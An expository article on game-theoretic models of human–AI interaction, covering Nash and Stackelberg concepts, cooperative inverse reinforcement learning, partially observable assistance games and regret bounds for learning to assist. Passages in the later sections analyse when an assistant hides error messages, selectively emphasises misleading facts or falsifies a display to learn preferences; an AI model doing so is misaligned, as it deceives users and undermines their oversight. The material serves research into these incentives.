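# Game-theoretic models of human–AI interaction and what they can prove about optimal agents

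## Games, players and the different meanings of "optimal"

A game-theoretic model of human–AI interaction is a mathematical description of a situation in which the result depends on the choices of both a person and an AI system. Game theory covers parties that share a goal as well as parties that compete. AI safety researchers use it to turn questions that are otherwise hard to settle into precise statements that they can prove or refute. For example, they can ask whether an AI system that is unsure what its user wants would let the user switch it off, or whether a person could judge correctly between two AI systems that both know far more than the person does. A proof holds for every system that meets the model's assumptions, but may not hold for others.

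Many of these theorems describe an "optimal" agent, but the word's meaning varies between papers. This section mostly covers those meanings and the few concepts from game theory and computer science that the later models use. We call the AI player the assistant throughout, whatever the papers call it.

### How an interaction becomes a game

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes games in terms of four elements: players, strategies, payoffs and information. Players make choices. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for a player. Information is what each player knows when it chooses, and a strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing based on that information.

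*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows how a conversation with a chatbot fits this form. A fictitious player called Nature first draws the state of the world at random, from probabilities that are common knowledge. This means that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In one example, the state consists of the features of two similar products, which the assistant knows and the user does not. The two exchange messages, the user picks a product, and each receives a payoff. The user's payoff depends on the product, but the assistant's depends only on the state and the conversation. This is because developers typically score a chatbot on how helpful its answers seem at the time. Such an assistant does well by stressing a surprising feature, even an unrepresentative one. The paper gives a numerical example in which a rational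 user gains nothing from the assistant, even though everything it says is accurate.

That result depends on the payoff the modellers gave the assistant, and other modellers choose differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives both players the person's payoff in the assistance game, where an assistant has to learn what the person wants. It also defines a policy as a function that takes everything a player has observed so far, including the other player's past actions, and returns the player's next action. In a game where both players move once, at the same time, there is no history, so a policy is just an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

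In one simple game of that kind, a person and an assistant each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Assistant chooses A | Assistant chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Person chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Person chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

There is no conflict of interest anywhere in this table, and it still leaves plenty of room for two competent players to do badly.

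### Optimal compared with what

A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against one given policy of the other player. If the person chooses A, the assistant's best response is A, which gives a payoff of 10 instead of 0, and if the person chooses B, it is B, which gives 6 instead of 0. The concept assumes that the other player's behaviour is known and fixed, however foolish it may be.

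A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, each a best response to the others. Both players choosing A is one equilibrium. Both choosing B is another, because a player who switched to A alone would drop from 6 to 0, yet each receives 4 less than if both had chosen A. In a third equilibrium, each player picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. Both actions then earn 3.75 on average, so neither player has a reason to change, and both are worse off than if they had both chosen B. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player's expectation about the other is correct but doesn't explain how that expectation arose.

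The *jointly optimal policy pair* is the pair with the highest shared expected payoff, here A and A. In a game with shared payoffs it is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would raise the payoff of both, and no pair has a higher payoff. But a Nash equilibrium need not be jointly optimal, as the equilibrium at B shows. The joint optimum relies on the strong assumption that the other player will play its half of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that their optimal pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns the private facts of the situation. They add that finding the pair is different from solving the game, because a real-world assistant has to cope with uncertainty about which policy the person is following.

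Letting one player move first removes the problem in the two-action game. If the person visibly commits to A, the assistant's best response is A and both get 10. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to a policy while anticipating the follower's best response. It requires that the leader can commit and can predict the response, and that the follower sees the commitment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate version for debate, where two AI systems argue before a limited human judge. In this version, each player may fall short of its best payoff by a small amount α.

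Stackelberg play can reward a leader for misstating what it wants. Immorlica and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant how much each option is worth. The assistant subtracts a penalty set by its designer from each stated worth and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose one document is worth 8 to the user and carries a penalty of 4, while another is worth 5 and carries none. An honest user gets the second document, because it scores 5 and the first scores 4. A user who claims that the first is worth 12 gets it, because its score rises to 8. This works if the user knows the penalties and the available options. Immorlica and colleagues show that when the options are uncertain, trying to steer the assistant can leave the user worse off.

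A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Theorems about dominant strategies are robust because they need no assumption about the other player's choice, but few interesting games have such strategies. The two-action game has none, since each player's best choice depends on the other's. If one cell is changed so that the pair earns 7 when the assistant chooses A and the person chooses B, A becomes dominant for the assistant. Choosing A then earns 10 instead of 0 if the person chooses A, and 7 instead of 6 if the person chooses B.

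Over many rounds, a player can also aim for *low regret*. Regret is the payoff lost compared with the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Suppose the person chose A 70 times and B 30 times in 100 rounds, and the assistant matched 58 of the A's and 10 of the B's, earning 640. Always choosing A would have earned 700, so the regret is 60. A learning method has low regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues. The usual guarantee holds even if the person is neither rational nor predictable.

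Ordinary regret is especially limited for assistants because it assumes the person's actions would have been the same whatever the assistant did. If both players choose B for 100 rounds, the assistant's regret is zero, even though the pair has earned 600 where 1,000 was possible. The person might have switched to A after seeing the assistant choose it a few times, but ordinary regret gives the assistant no credit for finding out. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) therefore defines a regret that measures the joint success of person and assistant. Its guarantees allow the person's preferences to change from round to round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can adapt during play.

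Finally, a player can maximise its *expected payoff under a prior*, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. If the assistant gives probability q to the person choosing A, then its expected payoff is 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B, so A is better whenever q exceeds 3/8. An assistant with q = 0.3 should choose B, which has an expected payoff of 4.2, compared with 3 for A. That choice is still optimal in this sense when the person picks A and both get nothing. How well it works in practice depends on whether the prior fairly describes the people the assistant will meet. A mismatch between the AI's model and the true situation is called misspecification, and a proof of optimality under the prior does not protect against it.

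### Decisions over time, and people who make mistakes

When only one agent is choosing, the problem is a decision process instead of a game. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, while game theory treats them as the product of other agents who are also reasoning. The standard decision process is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the current state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes the version with several agents, a Markov game, in which each agent's return depends on what all the others do.

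In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent does not see the full state, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these by Bayes' rule as it receives clues. The updated probabilities are its posterior. The two-action game becomes a small POMDP if there are two kinds of people. Suppose 30% of them favour A and 70% favour B, and each person picks the favoured action nine times in ten. At the start the assistant expects A with probability 0.34, so B is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 3.96 against 3.4 for A. After the assistant sees the person choose A once, the probability that this person favours A rises from 30% to about 79%. The chance of another A rises to about 73%, so the assistant should switch to A.

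This calculation turned a game into a decision process by fixing the person's policy in advance. Once one player's policy is given, finding the other's best response is a single-agent problem. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an earlier line of work treated the person as part of the environment, and that a person modelled this way has no incentive to teach. A real user who notices that the assistant is learning might choose A deliberately to send it a message, a possibility that the fixed policy leaves out.

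The people in this example erred at a constant rate. A more common model is the *noisily rational human*, who errs at random but less often when the error would lower the payoff more. In its usual form, called the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value and β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses purely by chance, and as β grows the person approaches a best response. In the two-action game with β = 0.1, if the assistant always chooses A, a mistake lowers the person's payoff by 10, and the person makes it about 27% of the time. If the assistant always chooses B, a mistake lowers the payoff by only 6, and the error rate rises to about 35%.

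People also make systematic errors, which random noise does not capture. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* instead models the human players with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and distort probabilities. Its AI players maximise expected payoff. A theorem's conclusions can depend as much on its model of the human as on its model of the assistant.

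### What a solver can and cannot compute

An optimal policy may exist even if no machine can feasibly find it. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a task by how the number of simple operations, or the amount of memory, it requires grows with the size of the input. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes according to the resources a solver may use.

P contains the problems that a solver can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a solver can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is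 significantly faster than trying all the groups.

PSPACE allows unlimited time but only a polynomial amount of memory. With that much memory, a solver can work out who wins a board game of limited length by following one line of play to its end, erasing it and starting the next. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof and the time spent checking it may both be exponentially long. Each of the four classes contains the ones before it.

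Finding the best joint policy for a team of two players with different information, a problem called a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case. Even writing down a full policy takes space that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a player receives one of two possible observations between rounds, a policy for 20 rounds has to specify an action for each of 1,048,575 possible histories.

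For NP the corresponding claim is still a conjecture. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a proof. AI models did settle two related questions that autumn. In October OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm brings no improvement for NP problems in general. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In response, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). These classes describe the hardest inputs, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems that people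 care about.

Theorists sometimes give a solver an *oracle*, a source it can query for answers instead of computing them itself. In the theory of debate, the oracle stands for human judgement, and the scarce resource is the number of questions the person has to answer.

Some problems lie outside all these classes because no amount of time or memory would solve them. A function is computable if some program returns the right value for every input, and a yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly on every input. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. Given any program that supposedly solved it, one could build a second program that stops exactly when the first program's answer is that the second runs forever.

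### Four questions for an optimality theorem

A proof that the optimal assistant in the two-action game chooses B needs to specify the measure of optimality, the person's behaviour, what the assistant knows and how much computation it can use. Choosing B can be half of a Nash equilibrium, and it can maximise expected payoff under a prior, but it is not part of the joint optimum. B is right if the person is set on B, but if the person would have followed the assistant to A, they each receive 4 less. When the assistant faced two kinds of people, observing a single A was enough to reverse the answer. In one round the assistant only has to compare two numbers, while over 20 rounds with private observations there are more possible policies than any computer could list.

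## Assistance games: an assistant that must learn what the person wants

An assistance game is a cooperative game between a person and an assistant. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant must learn this from the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named the basic version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

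Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is a good way to get the reward. The blog post *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a naive alignment plan: apply the method to a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in the method. The first is that a robot that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the person gets what they want. The second is that the method treats the robot as a passive observer and the person as someone who acts as if alone. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach coffee-making. A person who wanted the robot to learn might show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot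 might ask what a button does.

### The definition

A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩, where H stands for the human and R for the robot, meaning the assistant:

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the person and the assistant.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
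- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ stands for one thing the person might want, and r(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a step when the true parameter is θ.
- P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ, which stays fixed throughout. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the same reward and see each other's action, and the game moves to the next state. The assistant's policy can use all past states and actions but not past rewards, which could reveal θ.

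The definition does not require the person to teach or the assistant to learn. If these behaviours appear in a jointly optimal policy pair, it is because they raise the shared reward.

### From two players to one planner

Finding the best pair of policies looks like a decentralised POMDP, a kind of team problem that is NEXP-complete. These problems are so hard because each player keeps seeing things that the other does not. A good policy for one player then depends on what the other has probably seen, which includes clues about what the first player has seen, and so on. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact and a construction from control theory to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP.

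They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, which lists one action for each possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for the true θ.

A cooking game from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates such instructions. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and cannot tell the assistant which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The coordinator might tell the assistant to prepare bread, and tell the person to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup. The person's choice then reveals the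 recipe, and the pair can finish either meal in the second round. If the person started with meat, which both recipes need, the assistant would not learn which meal they want.

The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, and the coordinator's observations are the person's actions. The coordinator can reproduce the behaviour of any pair of policies exactly, by working out what the person's policy would do for each θ and expressing this as a decision rule. Conversely, the players can carry out any coordinator policy themselves, since each has seen everything the coordinator has seen and can work out its instructions. The best policy for the coordinator therefore gives a jointly optimal pair.

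In any POMDP, an optimal agent needs to remember only its posterior over the hidden states. Here the assistant observes the state s, so it needs to track only its posterior over θ. There is therefore a jointly optimal pair of policies in which the assistant acts only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the person acts on the state, that belief and θ itself. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the assistant doesn't need to distinguish between histories that lead to the same state and belief. But to update the belief correctly, the assistant has to know the person's decision rule. In the cooking game, it can infer from the person starting with bread that they want a sandwich only because a person who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes.

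In a general decentralised POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state must also include each player's private history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In CIRL, the number of hidden states stays at |S|·|Θ| however long the game lasts.

The coordinator, however, must choose among |A^H|^|Θ|·|A^R| instructions at every step. If the person and the assistant have four actions each, that makes 64 instructions with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues remove this growth with a planner that works backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed how the assistant will respond to each of the person's actions. Because the person knows the full state, the planner can calculate the person's best action for each θ directly, without trying every decision rule. It then searches only over the assistant's actions,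 of which the cooking game has four. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is optimal. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and larger games need approximate solvers.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a person who acts as if alone does not always teach the assistant best. A person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees this choice and makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, which ends the game.

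A person who considers only their own two items makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if θ is below 1/2. They are indifferent only at exactly 1/2, so the assistant practically never sees one of each. If the assistant sees two paperclips, its posterior for θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. In either case, all 92 items are of the better kind, which is worth 3/4 per item on average, so the expected total is 69.

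Now suppose θ is 0.49. The person slightly prefers staples and makes two, and the assistant makes 90 more. Those 90 are worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person had made one of each instead, they would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the assistant's. This works if the assistant infers from one of each that θ is near 1/2. An assistant that expects people to act as if they were alone already makes this inference, because such a person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2.

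The thresholds follow from comparing three totals. Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore best when neither of the other totals exceeds 51, which means θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The assistant's reading remains correct under these thresholds because the mean of θ in the middle range is 1/2. Each policy is thus a best response to the other, and the pair is jointly optimal.

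The expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%. At θ = 1/2, the middle option yields 51 instead of 46. This advantage of 5 falls linearly to zero at both thresholds, which are 10/92 apart, so its average over all values of θ is ½ × 5 × 10/92, or about 0.27. Two further cases help explain why the gain is so small.

| How the pair plays | Expected total |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the person and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
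| The person acts as if alone and the assistant infers θ | 69 |
| The pair is jointly optimal | 69.27 |
| The assistant knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Ordinary behaviour already reveals nearly everything the assistant can use, so deliberate teaching adds very little. The example proves that expert demonstration, the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, can be suboptimal, but it gives little indication of how much this matters elsewhere.

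The difference was much larger in a second test, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated person steer a robot around a grid, then placed the robot at a random point to act alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. An instructive demonstration also visited the other area of high reward. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that, over 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations reduced the robot's average loss, compared with a robot that knew the true reward, from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward depended on three features of the map, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it depended on ten. However, the simulated person was programmed with an exact model of how the robot drew its inferences.

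### A plan the players never made

To reach the joint optimum, the person and the assistant must coordinate before play, so the reduction assumes that someone can program both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the calculation might help train people to be better teachers.

The paperclip game shows how much harm a misunderstanding can do. A pair could instead use the opposite code, in which two staples are a request for 90 paperclips and two paperclips are a request for 90 staples. This is also a Nash equilibrium, with an expected total of about 68.3, because the person's own two items matter little next to the assistant's 90. But if a person using the normal code meets an assistant using the opposite one, the expected total drops to about 24.8, less than half of what the pair would get if the assistant ignored the person.

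Nobody would expect the opposite code in this game, since the literal reading is also the better one. In other games there is no such hint. Hadfield-Menell describes a person who demonstrates a task on a map without lava, after which the robot has to choose between a map with lava and one without. The person is equally likely to like or dislike lava, and at least two routes are equally good. If the person picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a joint optimum, because the pair does better if one route means that lava is good and the other that it is bad. The reverse convention works just as well, so a robot that has computed one optimal pair of strategies may meet a person who follows the other, and it would then misread the person's preference about lava every time.

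The person in the model is also unusual in knowing exactly what they want and always choosing the best action. Malik and colleagues' method still works if the person is only noisily rational, provided that the modeller knows how the person's errors depend on the value of each action. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is about an assistant that helps someone who is still finding out which of several options they like. According to Hadfield-Menell, the pair can learn as well as possible in that setting if the person's actions serve purely as signals, but can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes the signals wrongly. He also shows, in a related model where the person gives orders, that if the assistant's model of preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the assistant never entirely stops making mistakes, however long it watches.

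### Assistance compared with reward learning

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to produce outputs that score highly. Shah and colleagues (2020) argued that assistance games are superior to RLHF and other kinds of reward learning. According to the summary of their argument in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistance game combines learning about the reward and acting on it in a single policy, so useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning can emerge by itself.

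In the cooking game, an assistant that estimates the recipe before cooking has to wait or guess. The optimal assistant starts on the bread, which both recipes need, and learns which recipe the person wants from what they do in the meantime.

In theory, the two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning is the assistant's best response to a person who acts as if alone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF also fits the framework, as a game in which the person sees two outputs and can only pick one. Assistance has an advantage when the person can do more than that and the assistant expects them to. There is some evidence that learning systems can find such policies. In an experiment by Woodward and colleagues (2020), which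 the paper cites, neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

### When neither side sees everything

In CIRL both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues study partially observable assistance games, in which each player may see only part of it. The players still share the person's reward, but the assistant's actions can now affect what the person sees.

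The optimal assistant often reveals bad news. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which yields 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the expected payoff of running the experiment is −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff is 0.5. Earlier work had shown that RLHF can give an assistant an incentive to hide error messages for better ratings.

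Emmons and colleagues then ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever hide anything. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person strictly more information. "More information" here means that one could produce the less informative signal from the more informative one by adding noise, without knowing the true state.

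If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere with what the person observes. In any optimal pair of policies where the assistant hides something, it could reveal that information instead. The person could then blur the extra information themselves and act as before, so the payoff would be the same.

The argument fails when the assistant knows something that the person does not, because its choice of what to hide can then convey information. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and its only possible action is to remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person choosing from the full list has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. If the assistant removes the other three, the person is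 certain to pick it. Every optimal pair in this game involves interference, and the person can take the list at face value.

The shorter list is more useful, even though the first definition counts it as hiding information. Emmons and colleagues address this with a second definition, which considers the assistant's whole policy. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, so the assistant is not interfering under this definition. They prove that every game has an optimal pair without this kind of interference, but the proof requires the person to know the assistant's policy. A person who knows the policy can hold accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant does interfere, which is why they avoid the word "deception". Real users who don't know the policy don't have this protection.

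The second reason to interfere is to find out what the person wants. In another example, someone chooses between two computers on a cluster, both with ordinary processors. The assistant must later choose for them between a machine of this kind and one with graphics processors, and it does not know which they prefer. If it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine, it can learn the answer from their choice. Another optimal pair of strategies involves no false display. The person picks the first computer to signal a preference for graphics processors and the second to signal the opposite. But the person and the assistant must agree on this code in advance, and the person must follow it regardless of which of the two computers they prefer. If the person instead picks the computer they like better, the assistant's best response is to falsify the display.

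Human error is a third reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. With the summary, a noisily rational human with β = 1 always chooses between expected values of 4 and 0. They choose correctly about 98% of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.93. With the manual, half the decisions are between 1 and 0, and they get 27% of those wrong. This lowers the expected payoff to 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary. Emmons and colleagues attribute this to people being more likely to misread a long document, but the calculation doesn't include the document's length. The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

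A simulation shows how interference can both help and hurt. The person picks one of five products, whose value is the sum of two random attributes. The person sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant, which may see the other, can hide products from the person. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself. With a more rational person, hiding a few products conveyed some of the assistant's knowledge, but hiding too many left the person little chance to use their own. The best number of products to hide rose with the number of attributes the assistant could see. When it saw none, each hidden product lowered the payoff.

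Much of this interference becomes unnecessary if the two can talk. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free and unlimited communication in both directions, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant hides nothing and the person acts straightforwardly. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since messages take people time and the two sides may not understand each other. The third reason also remains, because the proof assumes a person who does not make mistakes. Communication would also make planning easier. Finding the best pair is again NEXP-hard when both sides have private observations. If they share everything they know, the problem becomes a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete and so probably easier.

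## Learning to play an assistance game, and why the exact optimum is out of reach

A jointly optimal pair of policies is only useful if someone can compute it and give each player their half. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who start without a plan and try to learn good policies by playing a small assistance game many times. They prove that suitable learning methods, using a feasible amount of computation, bring the pair in the long run to at least 63% of what the best joint policy would have earned. They also prove that no feasible method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

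### The repeated game

The game has N possible preferences, M_H actions for the person and M_A for the assistant. Before play starts, Nature fixes a preference for each of T rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on θ and the two actions.

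Unlike in CIRL, only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which it doesn't see in CIRL. It learns only the reward for the response it gave, whereas the person, who knows θ, can work out the reward for every other combination of their choices.

Suppose a person needs one of six tools each day and can signal to an assistant only by switching on a red or a blue lamp. The assistant then brings one of three boxes. Box A holds tools 1 to 3, box B holds tools 4 to 6, and box C holds tools 2 to 5. The reward is 1 if the box contains the right tool and 0 otherwise. In the best joint policy, red means box A and blue means box B, and the person always gets the right tool. If the pair settled on A and C instead, the person would never get tool 6.

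*Assistance regret* compares what the pair earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

regret = α · (total reward of the best joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward the pair received)

If the person needs each tool 100 times in 600 days, the best joint policy earns 600 and the pair that uses A and C earns 500. With α = 1, the regret is 100. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, the benchmark falls to 379 and the regret is −121. The pair can therefore keep missing tool 6 forever and still meet the guarantee at this lower level.

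### Too many policies to try

The person's policy assigns one of M_H actions to each of N preferences, and the assistant's policy assigns one of M_A responses to each of the person's actions, so there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) joint policies. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, that is 5^15, or about 30 billion. Doubling all three numbers raises the count to 10^30.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by rewriting the problem. For any given assistant policy, the person's best policy is easy to find, since for each preference they can take the action that leads to the highest reward. That leaves only the assistant's policies to compare, of which there are 3,125 in the smaller game but still ten billion in the larger one.

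An assistant policy is a set of pairs, one for each human action, that match the action with the assistant's response. The value of the set for a given θ is the reward of its best pair, because the person will use that one. A new pair therefore adds less if the set already contains good ones. In the workshop, answering red with box A serves three tools if blue brings nothing, but only one extra tool if blue already brings box C. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and there are efficient methods for maximising them approximately.

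The method used here first solves an easier problem in which responses can be blends. In the workshop, it could answer each colour with half of box A and half of box B, and count every tool as fully covered because two halves make a whole. The best blend is worth at least as much as the best real policy. But a real assistant has to bring one box, so the method then draws a box at random for each colour. If the draws are independent, both miss a given tool a quarter of the time, so the result is worth 75% of the blend. With ten signals that each supply a tenth of what is needed, the figure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. As the number of signals grows, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e but never below it.

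When rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, the total splits into layers, such as whether the set contains a pair worth at least 0.9. Each layer works like a tool that is either covered or missing. A central planner that controlled both players could use this method to keep its regret against the 63% benchmark to the order of √T.

### Two learners and no planner

In the real game, nobody controls both players, so the person simulates the planner. In each round, the person's algorithm computes the pair of policies the planner would choose and plays the person's policy. The assistant never sees its own policy in that pair and has to discover it from the rewards. For each action the person can take, the assistant runs a separate learning process to find the response that earns the highest reward.

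The total regret is then at most the sum of the planner's own regret, the reward lost while the assistant catches up each time the planner changes its policies, and a small allowance for bad luck. To keep the catch-up loss low, the planner has to change its policies rarely and the assistant has to adapt quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build a planner that changes its policies about √T times over T rounds. The loss from following p changes grows like √(T·p), so with p = √T it grows like T^(3/4).

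If the players agree on a code before they start, regret grows only like √T. Whenever the planner changes its policies, the person plays a secret random sequence of actions as an alarm, then uses further actions to encode the assistant's new policy. With five actions each and a million rounds, the alarm takes 18 rounds and the policy takes 5. The chance that the alarm ever occurs by accident is less than one in a million. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on √T, because when the person has only one action, the game becomes an ordinary prediction problem, for which √T is a known lower limit. It is not known whether the players can reach √T without a code.

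In both cases the average regret per round shrinks to zero, but the bounds are uninformative for short interactions. If each player has five actions, the logarithms are natural and the unstated constants are 1, the T^(3/4) bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about two trillion rounds. With the code, this takes about 250 million rounds. Actual regret may be much lower than the bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds may overstate the effect of the number of actions.

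### Why 63% is the ceiling

In the workshop, finding the best assistant policy means choosing one box for each of k colours so that together the boxes hold as many tools as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. It is easy with three boxes and two colours, but nobody knows an efficient method that solves every large case. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some k boxes hold every tool from cases where no k boxes hold more than slightly over 63% of them.

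A learning method with a better guarantee could be used to tell the two cases apart. A test would turn the boxes into an assistance game, draw the required tools at random and let the two learners play. If some choice of boxes holds everything, then with reasonable probability the learners will at some point use policies that earn clearly more than 63%. What each policy earns is easy to check, and the test answers yes if it finds such policies. In the other case no policy earns that much, so the test never gives a false yes. Problems with an efficient randomised test of this kind form the class RP. The existence of such a learning method would therefore imply that RP = NP, which most theorists believe to be false.

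The proof also applies to a central planner, so the difficulty doesn't come from poor communication. It holds even when the person's actions are pure signals and every reward is 0 or 1. Many particular games are still easy to solve.

The 63% guarantee can be weak. In the paperclip game with θ rounded to a finite set of values, 63% of the joint optimum is about 43.8, which is less than the 51.5 that an assistant gets by ignoring the person.

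### Preferences that react to earlier play

The guarantees depend on Nature fixing all the preferences in advance. If it can choose each one after seeing the earlier rounds, the pair can lose a constant amount per round forever.

The proof uses a game in which the assistant has to name the person's preference, and the person has one signal fewer than there are preferences. With three preferences and two signals, the best fixed code in hindsight leaves out the rarest preference and succeeds in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But in any round of actual play, there is a preference that the assistant would name correctly with probability at most one half. To do better than that for a given preference, the assistant must respond to some signal by naming that preference more than half the time. Each signal can meet this condition for only one preference, so two signals can't cover all three.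 Nature picks an uncovered preference every round, and the pair scores on average at least one-sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code.

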